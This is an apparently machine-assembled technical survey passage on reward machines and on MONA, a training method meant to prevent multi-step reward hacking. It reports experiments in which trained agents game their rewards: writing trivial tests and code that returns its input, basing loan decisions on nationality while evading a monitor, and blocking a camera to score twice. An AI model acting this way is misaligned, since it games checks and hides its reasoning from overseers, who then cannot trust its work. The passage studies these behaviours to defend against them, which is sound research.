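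V = [0.9x / (0.1 + 0.9x)] × [z(1.8y − 1) / (0.1 + 0.9z)]

The first factor accounts for the wait until the first reading, and the second is the value of u₁. The best choice is x = z = 1/9 and y = 7/9, so the agent asks most of the time and occasionally sends by chance. This policy has a value of 1/9, or about 0.11, compared with 0.81 for an agent that sees u. A send is permitted only if the action just before it was a request, so the agent leaks the file in breach of this rule in 2/9 of the episodes, even though the reward is correct throughout.

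An agent that doesn't see u may be able to infer it. A language-model agent can look for the approval in its context, as long as compaction has not removed it. But an agent capable of tracking the history may still fail to learn to do so. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember which squares were safe. They ran each of six network designs ten times. The network without memory succeeded in 6% of test episodes, and the five with memory succeeded in only 14–20%. When the researchers added a reward for visiting new squares, the best network with memory reached 63%, while the one without memory fell to zero.

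Malegaonkar and colleagues also tried a small penalty for each step off the path. The penalty left the optimal policy unchanged, but without the exploration bonus every network dropped to zero because the agents stopped exploring. The −1 in the running example could have a similar effect on an agent that can't tell u₁ from u₂. Most of its early attempts to send would be without permission, so it might stop sending before it learned that sending with permission earns a reward.

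*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent that could see the reward machine's memory with one that had to infer it. In a simulated box of moving balls, the agent first had to touch eight numbered balls. It then had to go back through their numbers in reverse order, touching one extra ball for each odd number and another for each even number. One agent received the machine's memory, one had a recurrent network that could learn to remember, and one had neither. In the smaller box, the agent with the machine's memory succeeded almost at once, while the recurrent agent improved but remained erratic. In the larger box, only the agent with the machine's memory learned the task.

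A memory that is sufficient for the reward may still be insufficient for choosing actions. In an example from *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent can see only the room it is in. A machine with a single state can give the correct reward, +1 for each cookie eaten, but the agent also needs to know whether there is a cookie and which room it has already checked. A machine with four states gives the same rewards and also keeps track of this. The running example would have the same problem if the approver never agreed after refusing once. The three states would still give the right reward, but they wouldn't record the refusal, so the agent would keep asking in vain.

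### What a finite memory can express

A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can express any reward that depends on the history through a finite number of regular expressions. Regular expressions are patterns built from single steps by sequence, choice and repetition, and they describe exactly the sets of histories that finite automata can recognise. A reward machine can therefore express loops, conditions, alternative orders and prohibitions.

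The even-length rule that past temporal logic can't express needs only two memory states, *even* and *odd*. Each p-step switches between them, and any other step returns the machine to *even*.

A reward machine cannot count without an upper limit, because its memory is finite. Suppose a machine with n memory states should give a reward whenever the agent has taken as many steps to the left as to the right. There are n + 1 histories that consist only of 0 to n steps to the left, so at least two of them must lead to the same memory state, for instance those with three and five steps. If the agent then takes three steps to the right, the machine gives the same reward in both cases, although the left and right steps are equal in number only in the first.

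An office rule such as "Send no more messages than the approver has agreed to" can have this form too, because it requires a count if unused approvals can accumulate. If at most ten can be outstanding, eleven memory states are enough. More generally, *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) proves that if episodes have a maximum length and the reward takes only finitely many values, some finite machine can encode any history-dependent reward over the detected events. For agents whose episodes end after a few hundred steps, the constraint is therefore the machine's size. A machine that counts to 200 is easy to store, but one that has to distinguish every possible sequence of 200 events is not.

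In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) add counters to the reward machine. In their example, the agent must see the letter A a number of times that varies between episodes, then B, then C as many times as it saw A. Their machine has two non-terminal states and one counter. It adds one to the counter for each A, changes state at B, subtracts one for each C, and gives a reward of 1 when the counter reaches zero. With two counters, a machine can carry out any computation that a computer program can.

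The added power can make learning much harder, because the agent has to learn what to do for each combination of counter values. Varricchione and colleagues therefore propose a stack, a list in which the machine can add or remove items only at the top. A stack suits tasks whose steps have to be undone in reverse order, such as withdrawing temporary access rights starting with the latest. In their test, an agent had to find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same path. The complete stack can hold any sequence of moves, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the path's length. But the agent needs only the top item to choose its next move on the way back.

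An agent that saw only the top item of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares. An agent that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest maze. Of two agents with a counter machine, one solved only the smallest maze and the other solved none. So the machine can sometimes hold much more than the agent sees, but the designer has to check that the hidden part never affects which action is best.

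### Counterfactual experience

A standard algorithm on the product learns about one memory state at a time. If the reporting agent asks for approval in u₀, it learns what asking does in u₀ and nothing about u₁. The machine's rules already contain the missing information, since they give the next memory state and the reward for an *approve* event in u₁ as well. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step from s to s′, the algorithm keeps the environment's part of the step and recalculates the machine's part for every memory state ū:

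(s, ū) → action a, reward δᵣ(ū, σ) → (s′, δᵤ(ū, σ))

The agent then learns from all of these steps as if they had happened. In the simplest case it uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the value of each action and updates it after each step:

q(s, u, a) ← (1 − α) q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next action a′, and α is the learning rate. If the step ends the episode, the term with the maximum is zero.

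The running example shows how much this can help. Suppose α = 1, all estimates start at 0, the environment state never changes, and the agent acts in the wrong order, sending an empty report, then asking for approval, then reading the file. All three actions start from u₀, and none earns a reward. The table shows the new estimates after each step.

| Step | Action | Estimate in u₀ | Estimate in u₁ | Estimate in u₂ |
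|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | Ask | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Read | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

After three steps the agent already has the optimal policy, since reading has the highest estimate in u₀, asking in u₁ and sending in u₂. It has never made an unapproved send, but it has learned that one carries a penalty of 1. Without the extra experience, it would have updated only the column for u₀, and every estimate would still be 0.

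Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every pair (s, u) infinitely often and the estimates are stored in a table. The convergence proof for standard Q-learning carries over because the environment moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) whatever the memory state, so each step that CRM adds has the right probability. The guarantee no longer holds when neural networks replace the table. The 2018 paper used a version called Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps a separate estimate for each memory state. With tables, QRM is identical to CRM with Q-learning.

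The proof fails if the environment's response depends on something in the history that s does not show. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that a step may be possible in one memory state but impossible in another, so replaying it there biases the estimates. Approval could easily cause this problem, because an approver may agree at once when nothing is at stake but read carefully when the draft contains confidential figures. If the environment state leaves out this difference, CRM replays the easy approvals from u₀ in u₁ and overestimates the value of asking there.

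CRM also needs an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from steps its current policy would not have produced. Q-learning is off-policy, but PPO, a common method for training language models, is not. In the test with the moving balls, Varricchione and colleagues used PPO and just gave the policy the machine's memory as an extra input.

Theoretical work on regret also supports sharing experience between memory states. Regret is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with following the optimal policy from the start. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, consider an environment with O states and A actions, a machine with Q memory states, and T steps in episodes of length H. A standard algorithm on the product can't guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(HQOAT). Their algorithm takes the machine's rules as known and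 pools data from all memory states to estimate only the environment's transitions. For large T, its regret grows as √(HOAT), apart from logarithmic factors. This main term doesn't depend on the number of memory states, and with 100 of them it is ten times smaller than the standard algorithm's.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder case, in which the machine's transitions are random and the agent doesn't know their probabilities. A key card, for example, may need several swipes before it works. The agent has to learn about the machine as well as the environment, but it can learn about each separately. The paper's regret bound adds the terms for the machine and the environment, whereas the bound for a standard algorithm multiplies them.

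### Experiments and computing cost

The main experiments compare learning with and without counterfactual experience. The baseline agents also receive the memory state, so the results measure the benefit of sharing experience, not of having a memory.

In the office world, an agent moves around a small grid with coffee, mail, an office and four marked places. It has four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, visit the four places in order, and deliver both coffee and mail. If it steps on a decoration, the decoration breaks and the agent fails the task. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues ran QRM and ordinary Q-learning 30 times each. QRM soon solved all four tasks optimally, while ordinary Q-learning had not found optimal policies after 50,000 steps.

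The 2020 paper repeated the comparison with CRM and 60 runs per method. CRM again learned all four tasks quickly and was far ahead of the baseline. With CRM, the agent can reuse experience from one task in the others. For example, if it passes the coffee machine on its way to deliver mail, it also learns the way there for the coffee tasks. When the agent trained only on the hardest task, delivering coffee and mail, CRM's lead was smaller because there was no experience from other tasks to reuse.

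The second environment resembles the game Minecraft and has ten tasks, each requiring the agent to collect materials and use tools. To make a bridge, for instance, the agent has to fetch iron and wood in either order and then use a factory. The 2020 experiments used ten random maps with six runs on each. CRM's advantage was much larger than in the office world. Rewards here come only at the end of longer sequences, and Q-learning alone rarely reaches them.

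Tables do not work in the third environment, the water world, because the positions and speeds of its moving balls are continuous. The agent has to touch balls of certain colours in a given order, and in the strictest tasks it fails if it touches a wrong ball. Toro Icarte and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network and trained it on ten tasks at once, with two runs on each of ten random maps. CRM performed best of all the methods, although it has no convergence guarantee with a neural network. It also found better policies when the agent trained only on the task of touching red, green and blue in strict order.

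CRM helps more when the agent can make progress on one stage while attempting another. In one task with a simulated running robot, the agent had to pass five points in a row and received a large reward only at the last. Experience from one stage was of little use for the others, and CRM's results were unreliable.

CRM needs fewer steps in the environment but more computation per step, since it makes one update for every memory state. With several tasks, it makes one for every memory state of every task. Toro Icarte and colleagues report these average running times:

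| Experiment | Baseline | CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds |
| Minecraft-like, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Minecraft-like, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours |

Training on one task in the water world took only 10% longer than the baseline because a graphics processor carried out many of the extra updates in parallel. With ten tasks, there were too many updates to handle this way, and training took more than seven times as long as the baseline.

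## Getting the machine from people, text or data

The reporting agent's machine fits in a nine-cell table, but an approver who knows the rule well may still be unable to fill it in. Researchers obtain machines in five ways, each of which needs something different from people.

| Route | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Write it by hand | Every transition, and a detector for the events |
| Translate a formula | The rule in temporal logic, and a detector |
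| Generate it from text | An unambiguous description, and a check of the result |
| Infer it from rewards | Rewards for many histories, including forbidden ones |
| Infer it from comparisons | Consistent rankings of histories |

A handwritten machine is usually a list of edges. In the notation of *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), the edge ⟨u₁, breach, *send*, −1⟩ means that a send in u₁ leads to *breach* and gives a reward of −1. Experts make mistakes even in short lists. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, 2023) found that six of the ten published machines for the Minecraft-like tasks were ambiguous, because two edges out of one state could apply in the same step. They had to add a state for that case. Translating a formula into a machine avoids this kind of error because a program builds the transitions, but someone still has to write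 the formula.

### From a description in words

Language models can now draft the whole machine. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o a task description and a picture of the environment. The model writes the machine, the labelling function in Python, and a short instruction for each memory state. A second model criticises each draft over several rounds, and a person can correct the result. The agent receives the current instruction as a vector of numbers, so practice picking up a blue key also helps it pick up a red one.

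Agents trained with these machines solved three grid-world tasks with long chains of keys and doors, while all the baselines failed. In a Minecraft-like world, they learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond made little progress. These results show that the machines were useful for training, but not that every transition was right, because an agent can succeed with a machine that is wrong about histories the agent never produces. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested correctness on 1,000 generated tasks. Larger models did better, but another language model judged whether the machines were correct.

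Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *RM-VLM*, comparing generated machines with expert-written ones. They ran the model Gemma-4-31B ten times on each of twelve tasks, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle."

| How the model wrote the machine | Correct |
|---|---|
| In one piece, using the expert's events | 87 of 120 |
| As sub-tasks that a program combined, using the expert's events | 120 of 120 |
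| As sub-tasks, using events the model chose itself | 114 of 120 |

The model failed every time it wrote the machine in one piece for three robot tasks whose steps can come in several orders. The six failures in the last row were malformed machines with errors that a program can detect, such as two conflicting edges.

The events were harder to get right than the machine. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, labelled the events in each image. It was 99.6% accurate on a simple grid but only 85.7% on the robot scenes. For "the window is fully open", its accuracy was 59%, while always answering no would have scored 64%. In the task of closing a drawer and a window and then locking both, the agent succeeded in 53% of episodes, compared with 97% when it had the true labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% on this task, so the labels were not the only cause of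 the lower success rate. All these agents trained with expert-written machines, so the success rates don't reflect any errors in generating the machines.

Dividing the work this way still beat asking the vision-language model whether the whole task was complete. On the three-triangle task, agents succeeded in every episode with the machine and in 14% of episodes with the model's overall verdict as reward. One image of the grid does not show which triangles the agent has already visited. A model that serves as approver may likewise do better if it only recognises single events while a machine tracks their order.

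The test descriptions leave little room for interpretation, unlike most office rules. The running rule, for instance, leaves open what happens if the agent sends before reading anything. A machine generated from it will handle that case in some way, and the approver may never notice how. The methods below start from judgements of particular histories instead.

### From observed rewards

A passive learner takes a fixed log of events and rewards and looks for the smallest machine that reproduces it, because a large enough machine could memorise the log. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) turns this search into a constraint problem with a yes-or-no variable for every possible transition. A solver first tries a machine with one memory state, and the program adds another state whenever no solution exists.

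Suppose the log contains only *read, send* with a final reward of −1 and *read, approve, send* with a final reward of +1. Two memory states are enough to fit this log, with an approval moving the machine from one to the other. The log has no example of a second read after an approval, so the solver may produce a machine in which the permission still holds after that read.

An active learner can try the missing history. Most active methods build on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two kinds of question: what output follows a given sequence (a membership query), and whether a candidate machine is correct (an equivalence query). If the candidate is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample.

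In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020), the agent answers membership queries by acting. It computes the policy most likely to produce the required events, and resets the environment whenever an attempt goes wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability α, the chance of success within n attempts is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, which is 89% for α = 0.2 and n = 10. To learn the penalty for sending a message without approval, the agent has to send one that way, so an office agent would need a simulated office.

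For equivalence queries, an expert first names a long-run average reward that the agent should be able to reach. If the best policy under the candidate machine has a lower expected average, the machine must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Otherwise the agent follows that policy until it receives a reward that the machine did not predict. Rens and colleagues prove that the learner eventually finds a machine whose best policy has an expected average at least as high as the expert's figure, provided the figure is achievable.

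The machine can still be wrong about sequences of actions the agent never tries. For example, an agent that always reads, asks and sends earns full reward whether or not a second reading cancels the permission, and because it never reads twice, it never learns which rule is correct.

### From comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a number. REMAP, the algorithm of Hsiung and colleagues, therefore replaces membership queries with comparisons between two histories. It needs a list of the possible events and rewards, here −1, 0 and +1. The approver ranks histories by the reward due at the last step, and may call two of them equal. For the reporting agent, a run could go like this:

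1. The approver compares the empty history, *read*, *approve* and *send*, and calls them all equal. One memory state explains these answers.
2. REMAP proposes a machine with one state that always gives 0. The approver rejects it with a counterexample: *read, send* should end in −1.
3. REMAP adds this history to its table. The empty history and *read* looked equal, but *send* and *read, send* are not, so they must lead to different memory states. REMAP adds a column for what happens if the agent sends next.
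4. The approver ranks the new entries. REMAP doesn't know their values yet, only their order.

| History so far | Rank now | Rank after one more *send* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | middle | middle |
| *read* | middle | low |
| *read, approve* | middle | high |
| *read, approve, read* | middle | low |

5. Each distinct row becomes a memory state. The first three rows are u₀, u₁ and u₂, and the fourth matches the second, so a reading in u₂ leads back to u₁.
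6. Three ranks and three possible rewards allow only one assignment, so low is −1, middle is 0 and high is +1. REMAP proposes a second machine.

This machine is nearly right, but it returns to its starting state when an episode ends. The last step of the counterexample *read, send, read, send* should earn nothing. Accounting for this adds a state for "episode over", which makes the third machine correct.

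Comparing *read, send* with *read, approve, send* separates u₁ from u₂, but comparing *read* with *read, approve* does not, since both deserve 0 so far. An approver might still prefer *read, approve* because it looks like progress. The answers would then contain four ranks for three possible rewards, and the solver would find no solution.

A different mistake would go unnoticed. If the approver rates *read, approve, send* and *read, approve, read, send* as equal, the fourth row becomes identical to the third. The answers are still consistent with each other, so REMAP builds a machine in which permission still holds after a second reading.

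The final table has 52 histories. A program could fill in the 32 that continue after the end of the episode, which leaves 20 for the approver to rank. For a machine with n states and k possible rewards, REMAP proposes at most n + k − 1 candidates, or eight here. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

An approver can't easily inspect a whole machine, so Hsiung and colleagues also let the teacher check each candidate on random histories. To keep the error rate below ε with probability 1 − d, the teacher needs at least

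(1/ε) × (ln(1/d) + j ln 2)

histories for the j-th candidate. With ε = 1% and d = 5%, the third candidate needs 508.

REMAP was tested with exact checks and with random checks on four office tasks and ten Minecraft-like tasks. With exact checks, it always found the correct machine. With random checks, the share of correct machines approached 100% as the number of samples grew. The teacher in these experiments was a program that had the correct machine and always gave consistent answers.

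### Noisy rewards

People score inconsistently, which causes problems for ordinary inference. If a person scores the same events 0.9 one day and 1 the next, no deterministic machine can reproduce both scores. If the histories differ in some irrelevant detail, the solver may add memory states to explain the difference in scores.

In a stochastic reward machine, each transition has a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. Corazza and colleagues, who first published the method in 2022, assume a known limit on the noise and accept a machine if every observed reward lies within that limit of the transition's average. They tested it on a mining task with fluctuating ore prices and on a farming task. Their method learned the optimal policy in both, while an earlier method without a noise limit kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. A third method, which replayed each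 history and averaged the rewards, was slower on the mining task and got stuck on the farming task, where the same history rarely occurs twice.

A noise limit allows for scores that vary slightly, but not for outright mistakes. If the limit is 0.3 and the approver once gives +1 to *read, send*, which normally gets −1, no machine of any size can fit both scores. Raising the limit to 1 fixes this, but a transition with an average of 0 is then within the limit of both scores, so the learner no longer needs to distinguish u₁ from u₂.

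Probabilistic reward machines put the randomness in the transitions. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, give the example of an office coffee machine that makes weak coffee 10% of the time. The agent earns nothing for delivering it, although it did everything right. Their version of L* treats two histories as different only if the frequencies of some reward differ by more than

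√(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√N + 1/√N′)

where N and N′ count the samples of each history and α is one divided by the cube of the total number of samples. This test tolerates outright mistakes, but it needs many ratings. In a run with 20,000 samples, two histories that earn +1 in 90% and 10% of cases need about 95 ratings each before the test separates them. If the rates are 90% and 80%, they need about 6,100 each.

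### Learning the detector as well

All these methods take the labelling function as given. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) instead start from a known machine and train a neural network to recognise its events, using only the rewards as the training signal. The network outputs a probability for each event, so the memory becomes a set of probabilities. If the memory was certainly u₁ and the network gives an 80% chance that a message was an approval, the new memory assigns 80% probability to u₂. Every step is differentiable, so an error in the predicted reward can be used to correct the network.

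In tests on small grid worlds, the agent saw either its coordinates or an image. It earned almost as much reward as an agent using a reward machine with a perfect detector, and more than one using a recurrent network. The detector learned little from rewards that came only at the end, so the researchers also rewarded progress through the machine.

A detector can predict every reward correctly and still assign the wrong symbols to events. With five symbols, there are 3,125 ways to assign one symbol to each true event. For tasks about visiting objects, an average of 27.3 assignments, including the correct one, fitted every possible history. For tasks that also forbade some objects, the average was 6. Limited data makes the problem worse. If the approver agreed to every request during training, a detector that mistakes the request for the approval predicts all the rewards correctly.

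*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) applies the same approach to tasks written in temporal logic. Dewidar and Umili (2025) learn the machine and the detector together in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*. Their agents generally earned more reward than recurrent networks in the same kind of grid world, especially on tasks with forbidden objects, where each violation brought an immediate penalty. They had to tell the learner the correct number of symbols. The symbols it learns have no names, so an approver would struggle to check the resulting rule.

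### Human approvers

Even a careful approver makes too many mistakes for exact inference. Ranking 20 histories takes at least 19 comparisons, and if each answer has a 95% chance of being right, all 19 are right only 38% of the time. Repeating each question helps correct occasional slips, but not cases the approver consistently misjudges. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent teachers to future work.

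An approver who changes their mind causes a different problem. Suppose the company decides in March that rereading an unchanged file no longer cancels permission. The log then contains both −1 and +1 for the same history, and a method designed for noisy ratings may treat the ratings under the new policy as errors. The designer can discard the older ratings or add the policy change as an event that the machine reads.

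Rare histories are the hardest to cover. If one history in 1,000 contains a send after a cancelled permission, a random sample of 508 histories will contain none of them 60% of the time. A machine that gets every such case wrong can still meet the 1% error limit. Collecting more ratings of ordinary work is an expensive way to cover these cases.

Choosing the histories deliberately requires fewer judgements from the approver. A language model can draft several machines from the written rule, and a program can compute the shortest history on which two drafts disagree. Hsiung and colleagues used a standard algorithm of this kind as the teacher. If permission remains valid after a second reading in one draft but not in the other, the shortest such history is *read, approve, read, send*, and the approver can settle the question with one judgement. This does not help if all the drafts share a mistake.

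## Approval as a reward for one step at a time

An approver's judgements can also train the agent directly, without a reward machine. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, uses the approver's forecasts as the reward, with a one-step horizon. The agent should learn only plans that made sense to the approver in advance. MONA doesn't depend on anyone noticing bad behaviour, whereas the usual remedy for reward hacking is to change the reward after someone notices it.

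### The objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, so an action also gets credit for later rewards. Myopic optimisation keeps only the reward for the current step, r(s, a). By itself this makes for a poor agent. The reporting agent earns nothing at the moment it reads the file or asks for approval, so one-step training would give it no reason to do either. MONA adds a second kind of reward:

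r_MONA(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The instantaneous reward rᴵ is the environment's reward for the step. The foresight approval rᴬ is the approver's estimate of how much the action has improved the agent's prospects. For example, an approver who expects a request for permission to lead to a useful report might score the request 0.9. The agent then learns to ask, although the environment only rewards sending the report later. In practice, a designer may collect a single score that combines both.

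In the coding task from the first section, the agent writes tests and then code. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests are equally correct and earn 0.1 each. The agent's code then passes all of the easy tests, for a reward of 1, but only 70% of the thorough ones, for a reward of 0.7. With no discounting, the totals are 1.1 and 0.8, so ordinary training reinforces writing easy tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's own reward, which is 0.1 either way, so it favours neither kind of test.

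MONA therefore removes a reason to write easy tests, but an approver who wants thorough tests still has to score them higher. If thorough tests tend to contain more mistakes, scoring for correctness alone favours easy tests, even with a short horizon.

The change to the training code is small. After collecting an episode, the program cuts it into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs the usual update. The agent still acts over many steps and can see what happened earlier, but each action is credited only with the reward and approval for its own step.

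### Why later rewards drop out

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. The graph contains the agent's decision, the rewards that training maximises for that decision, and the states in between. By an existing criterion, the agent has an incentive to control a quantity X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to one of those rewards.

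The diagram numbers the states so that action aᵢ leads to state sᵢ. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward rⱼ counts, and a path leads to each of them:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA only two rewards count for aᵢ, and the paths to them are short:

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ
aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ

The action still affects later states, but nothing that training maximises for this action depends on them. This directly implies the theorem that a MONA agent has an incentive to control sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, but not any later state or reward.

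One remaining incentive is to influence the approval itself. The agent gains if it can make a poor action look promising to the approver, and the theorem does not rule this out. The theorem also requires that the diagram have no arrow from later states to the approval. If the approver waits to see what happens before scoring the action, the diagram gains the path aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → rᵢᴬ, and the agent again has an incentive to control later states.

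Removing the incentive for multi-step hacks also doesn't guarantee that an agent will never carry one out. It could do so by accident if each step looked good on its own. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be rare, because long strategies that look good but turn out badly are hard to find without searching for them.

### Tests, loans and a camera

The main experiments compare ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in three environments. Both methods get the same supervision but differ in whether later rewards count towards earlier actions. In the two language-model tasks, the reward for the first step serves as the approval. Both tasks use Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers chose to train on only two steps per episode.

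The first environment, the coding task, has 1,149 short Python problems, 500 of which the researchers kept for evaluation. A fixed language model scores each of the agent's tests 1 if it is both valid and correct, 0.3 if it is only one of these, and 0 if it is neither. This scoring model doesn't check whether the tests cover the problem. The reward for code is the fraction of the agent's own tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 for every character. The reward for tests has a weight of 0.1, so perfect tests add as much reward as shortening the code by 50 characters. The agent already programmed well, so the researchers told it in the prompt to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

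For the first 300 to 400 training steps, the two agents improved similarly, although the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. By about step 500 they had diverged. On a problem that asked for a sorted list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Leaving out that call saves eight characters, which reduces the length penalty by 0.016, so the penalty and the easy tests both favored not sorting. Later the ordinary agent returned a constant.

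Across ten runs per method, the ordinary agents earned more of the reward measured in training, but the MONA agents did better on separate high-quality tests. Both tried the multi-step hack during training, so a lack of exposure to it does not explain MONA's advantage.

In the second environment, the agent writes a summary of a loan application and then accepts or rejects the application based on the summary alone. It should ignore the applicant's nationality, and another language model penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers generated the applications so that nationality predicts the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that doesn't use nationality can therefore earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

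| Measurement | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for decisions | Well above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Penalty from the monitor, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Effect of changing only the nationality | Large drop in reward | Almost none |

The last row shows the results of an intervention in which the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same answer as correct. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality even though the monitor had found almost nothing to penalise. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality. The pattern held in all five runs of each method.

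The monitor may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the outcome was much the same. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid such mentions before this training.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the loan hack needed two steps. They gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and measured how much the reward fell when the copy made the decisions. Early in ordinary training the drop was small, so a suitable summary was enough to steer the untrained copy. The drop grew later, which suggests that the summary and the decision had adapted to each other. MONA removes the incentive in both cases, because the reward for the hack always arrives at the second step and the summary is credited only with reward from the first.

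The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of +1 for each box in the hole and −0.01 for each step, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both and get nearly twice the reward.

Here the researchers could control the quality of the approval. They computed the best policy for the intended task, used its expected future reward as the foresight approval, and added random noise. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera, but the agent with MONA's one-step horizon did not. More accurate approval made the intended behaviour more consistent. Without any approval, an agent with a short horizon could not solve the task.

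A separate run started from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training replaced that policy with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, because only steering exploration away from the hack couldn't have undone a hack the agent already performed.

These results show that the mechanism works under favourable conditions. In Camera Dropbox, the approver's scores came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, and a designer lacks such a policy when a task is new. The language-model tasks are more realistic but stop after two steps. A further environment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers had expected ordinary training to produce lasting collusion across auctions, but although the agents tried several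 ways of coordinating, they ended up bidding against each other under both methods.

### Six ways to construct the approval

The approval can come from a hand-written rule, human ratings, a reward model trained on such ratings, or a language model that applies written principles. Nobody needs the approval while the agent is working, so an approver could spend weeks investigating a single action before scoring it. The agent may explain its action first, although this gives it another chance to persuade the approver of something false.

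The main restriction is that the approval should not depend on what actually happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues list six constructions, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The approver forecasts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Excludes any plan that the approver could not carry out |
| The approver forecasts how useful the action is if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | Depends on the approver's understanding of the plan |
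| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | The forecaster may foresee a hack and count it as success |
| The approver finishes the task in an accurate simulator or the real environment, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the approver into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the approver uses the result | Allows every hack that works in the simulator |
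| The approver uses the real outcome and repeats the calculation of ordinary reinforcement learning | Removes all the protection |

The second construction matches the main experiments, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases. The approver's task is easier than in the first, because judging a plan is usually easier than devising one and carrying it out.

The third row is easy to underestimate because a more accurate forecast of the reward can make the approval worse if the approver doesn't understand the forecast. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary would lead to a high reward because of the applicant's nationality. Their job is to forecast the reward, so they would bid the price up, and the approver would relay the high forecast without knowing the reason for it.

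Under the second construction, the approver scores the reporting agent's draft on whether it is likely to help the client. An approver who waits for the client's reply before scoring is using the construction at the other end of the list. That approver would give a draft with invented figures a higher score if the client praised it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval that depends on a result. In the loan task, they replaced the rating of the summary with a trial run, keeping the horizon at one step. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval. The agent soon learned to exploit the frozen model. The intervention again showed that nationality affected the decisions, an effect that was absent when a language model rated the summary.

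Freezing the second model removes one problem, because the agent no longer sets things up for a later, trained version of itself. But the frozen model still responds to the summary, so the agent can learn which summaries lead to high-reward decisions. The experiment therefore separates the two parts of MONA, myopic optimization and non-myopic approval. A one-step horizon offers little protection when the approver's score already includes the result of the next step.

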